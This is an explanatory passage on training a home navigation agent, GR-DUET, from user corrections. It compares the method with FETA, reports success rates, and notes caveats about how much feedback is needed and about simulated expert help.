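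This treats confident errors very differently from FETA. Suppose the agent gave the living-room door a probability of 0.98 and the correct balcony door 0.02. A training step of size 1 on the corrected route adds 0.98 to the balcony door's logit and subtracts 0.98 from the living-room door's, which lowers the living-room door's probability to 0.87. After two more steps, the balcony door has the higher probability. One "no" in FETA would change each logit by only 0.075 and leave the living-room door at 0.977. The user also answers after every episode, so high confidence doesn't prevent correction.

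The table gives results for GR-DUET in GSA-R2R's homes. In the last row, the agent also reloads its stored map of each building.

| Version | SR | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| GR-DUET | 66.96 | 61.22 |
| After training on user feedback | 76.33 | 70.99 |
| With the stored map as well | 79.04 | 74.40 |

Yu and colleagues describe this as training on 500 feedback samples, but they also count 12,000 corrected routes. The test covers 24 buildings, so 500 appears to be the number per building. A household giving ten instructions a day would need 50 days to supply that many. With 100 instructions and 100 answers, the success rate was already 72.29%.

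The agent has to explore before its map is useful. After 100 instructions, it had visited 77% of the points in the buildings, and only 40% of the reconstructed routes matched the reference routes. After 500, it had visited 94% of the points, and 88% of the routes matched. Exact matches did not matter much, because the agent's success rate was the same when Yu and colleagues removed the routes that differed from the reference and trained it again.

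The method also worked for several users. Joint training on feedback from five people, with instructions written in each person's style, raised GR-DUET's success rate from 61.52% to 71.43%.

These gains are larger than FETA's on the same kind of test, but the comparison is uneven. FETA updates the agent between episodes, and its score includes early episodes, when the agent had received little feedback. Yu and colleagues collect the answers first, retrain the agent for about 82 hours on one graphics card and then return it to the same buildings. They also mix in the original training data, which helps prevent forgetting but requires the manufacturer to keep that data available.

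The simulated training may give the agent more help than users could. It uses DAgger, which needs an expert to supply the correct actions, and Yu and colleagues say this expert can score actions against the true route. If it did so during adaptation, the agent learned from information that its users had not given and that would not be available in a real house.
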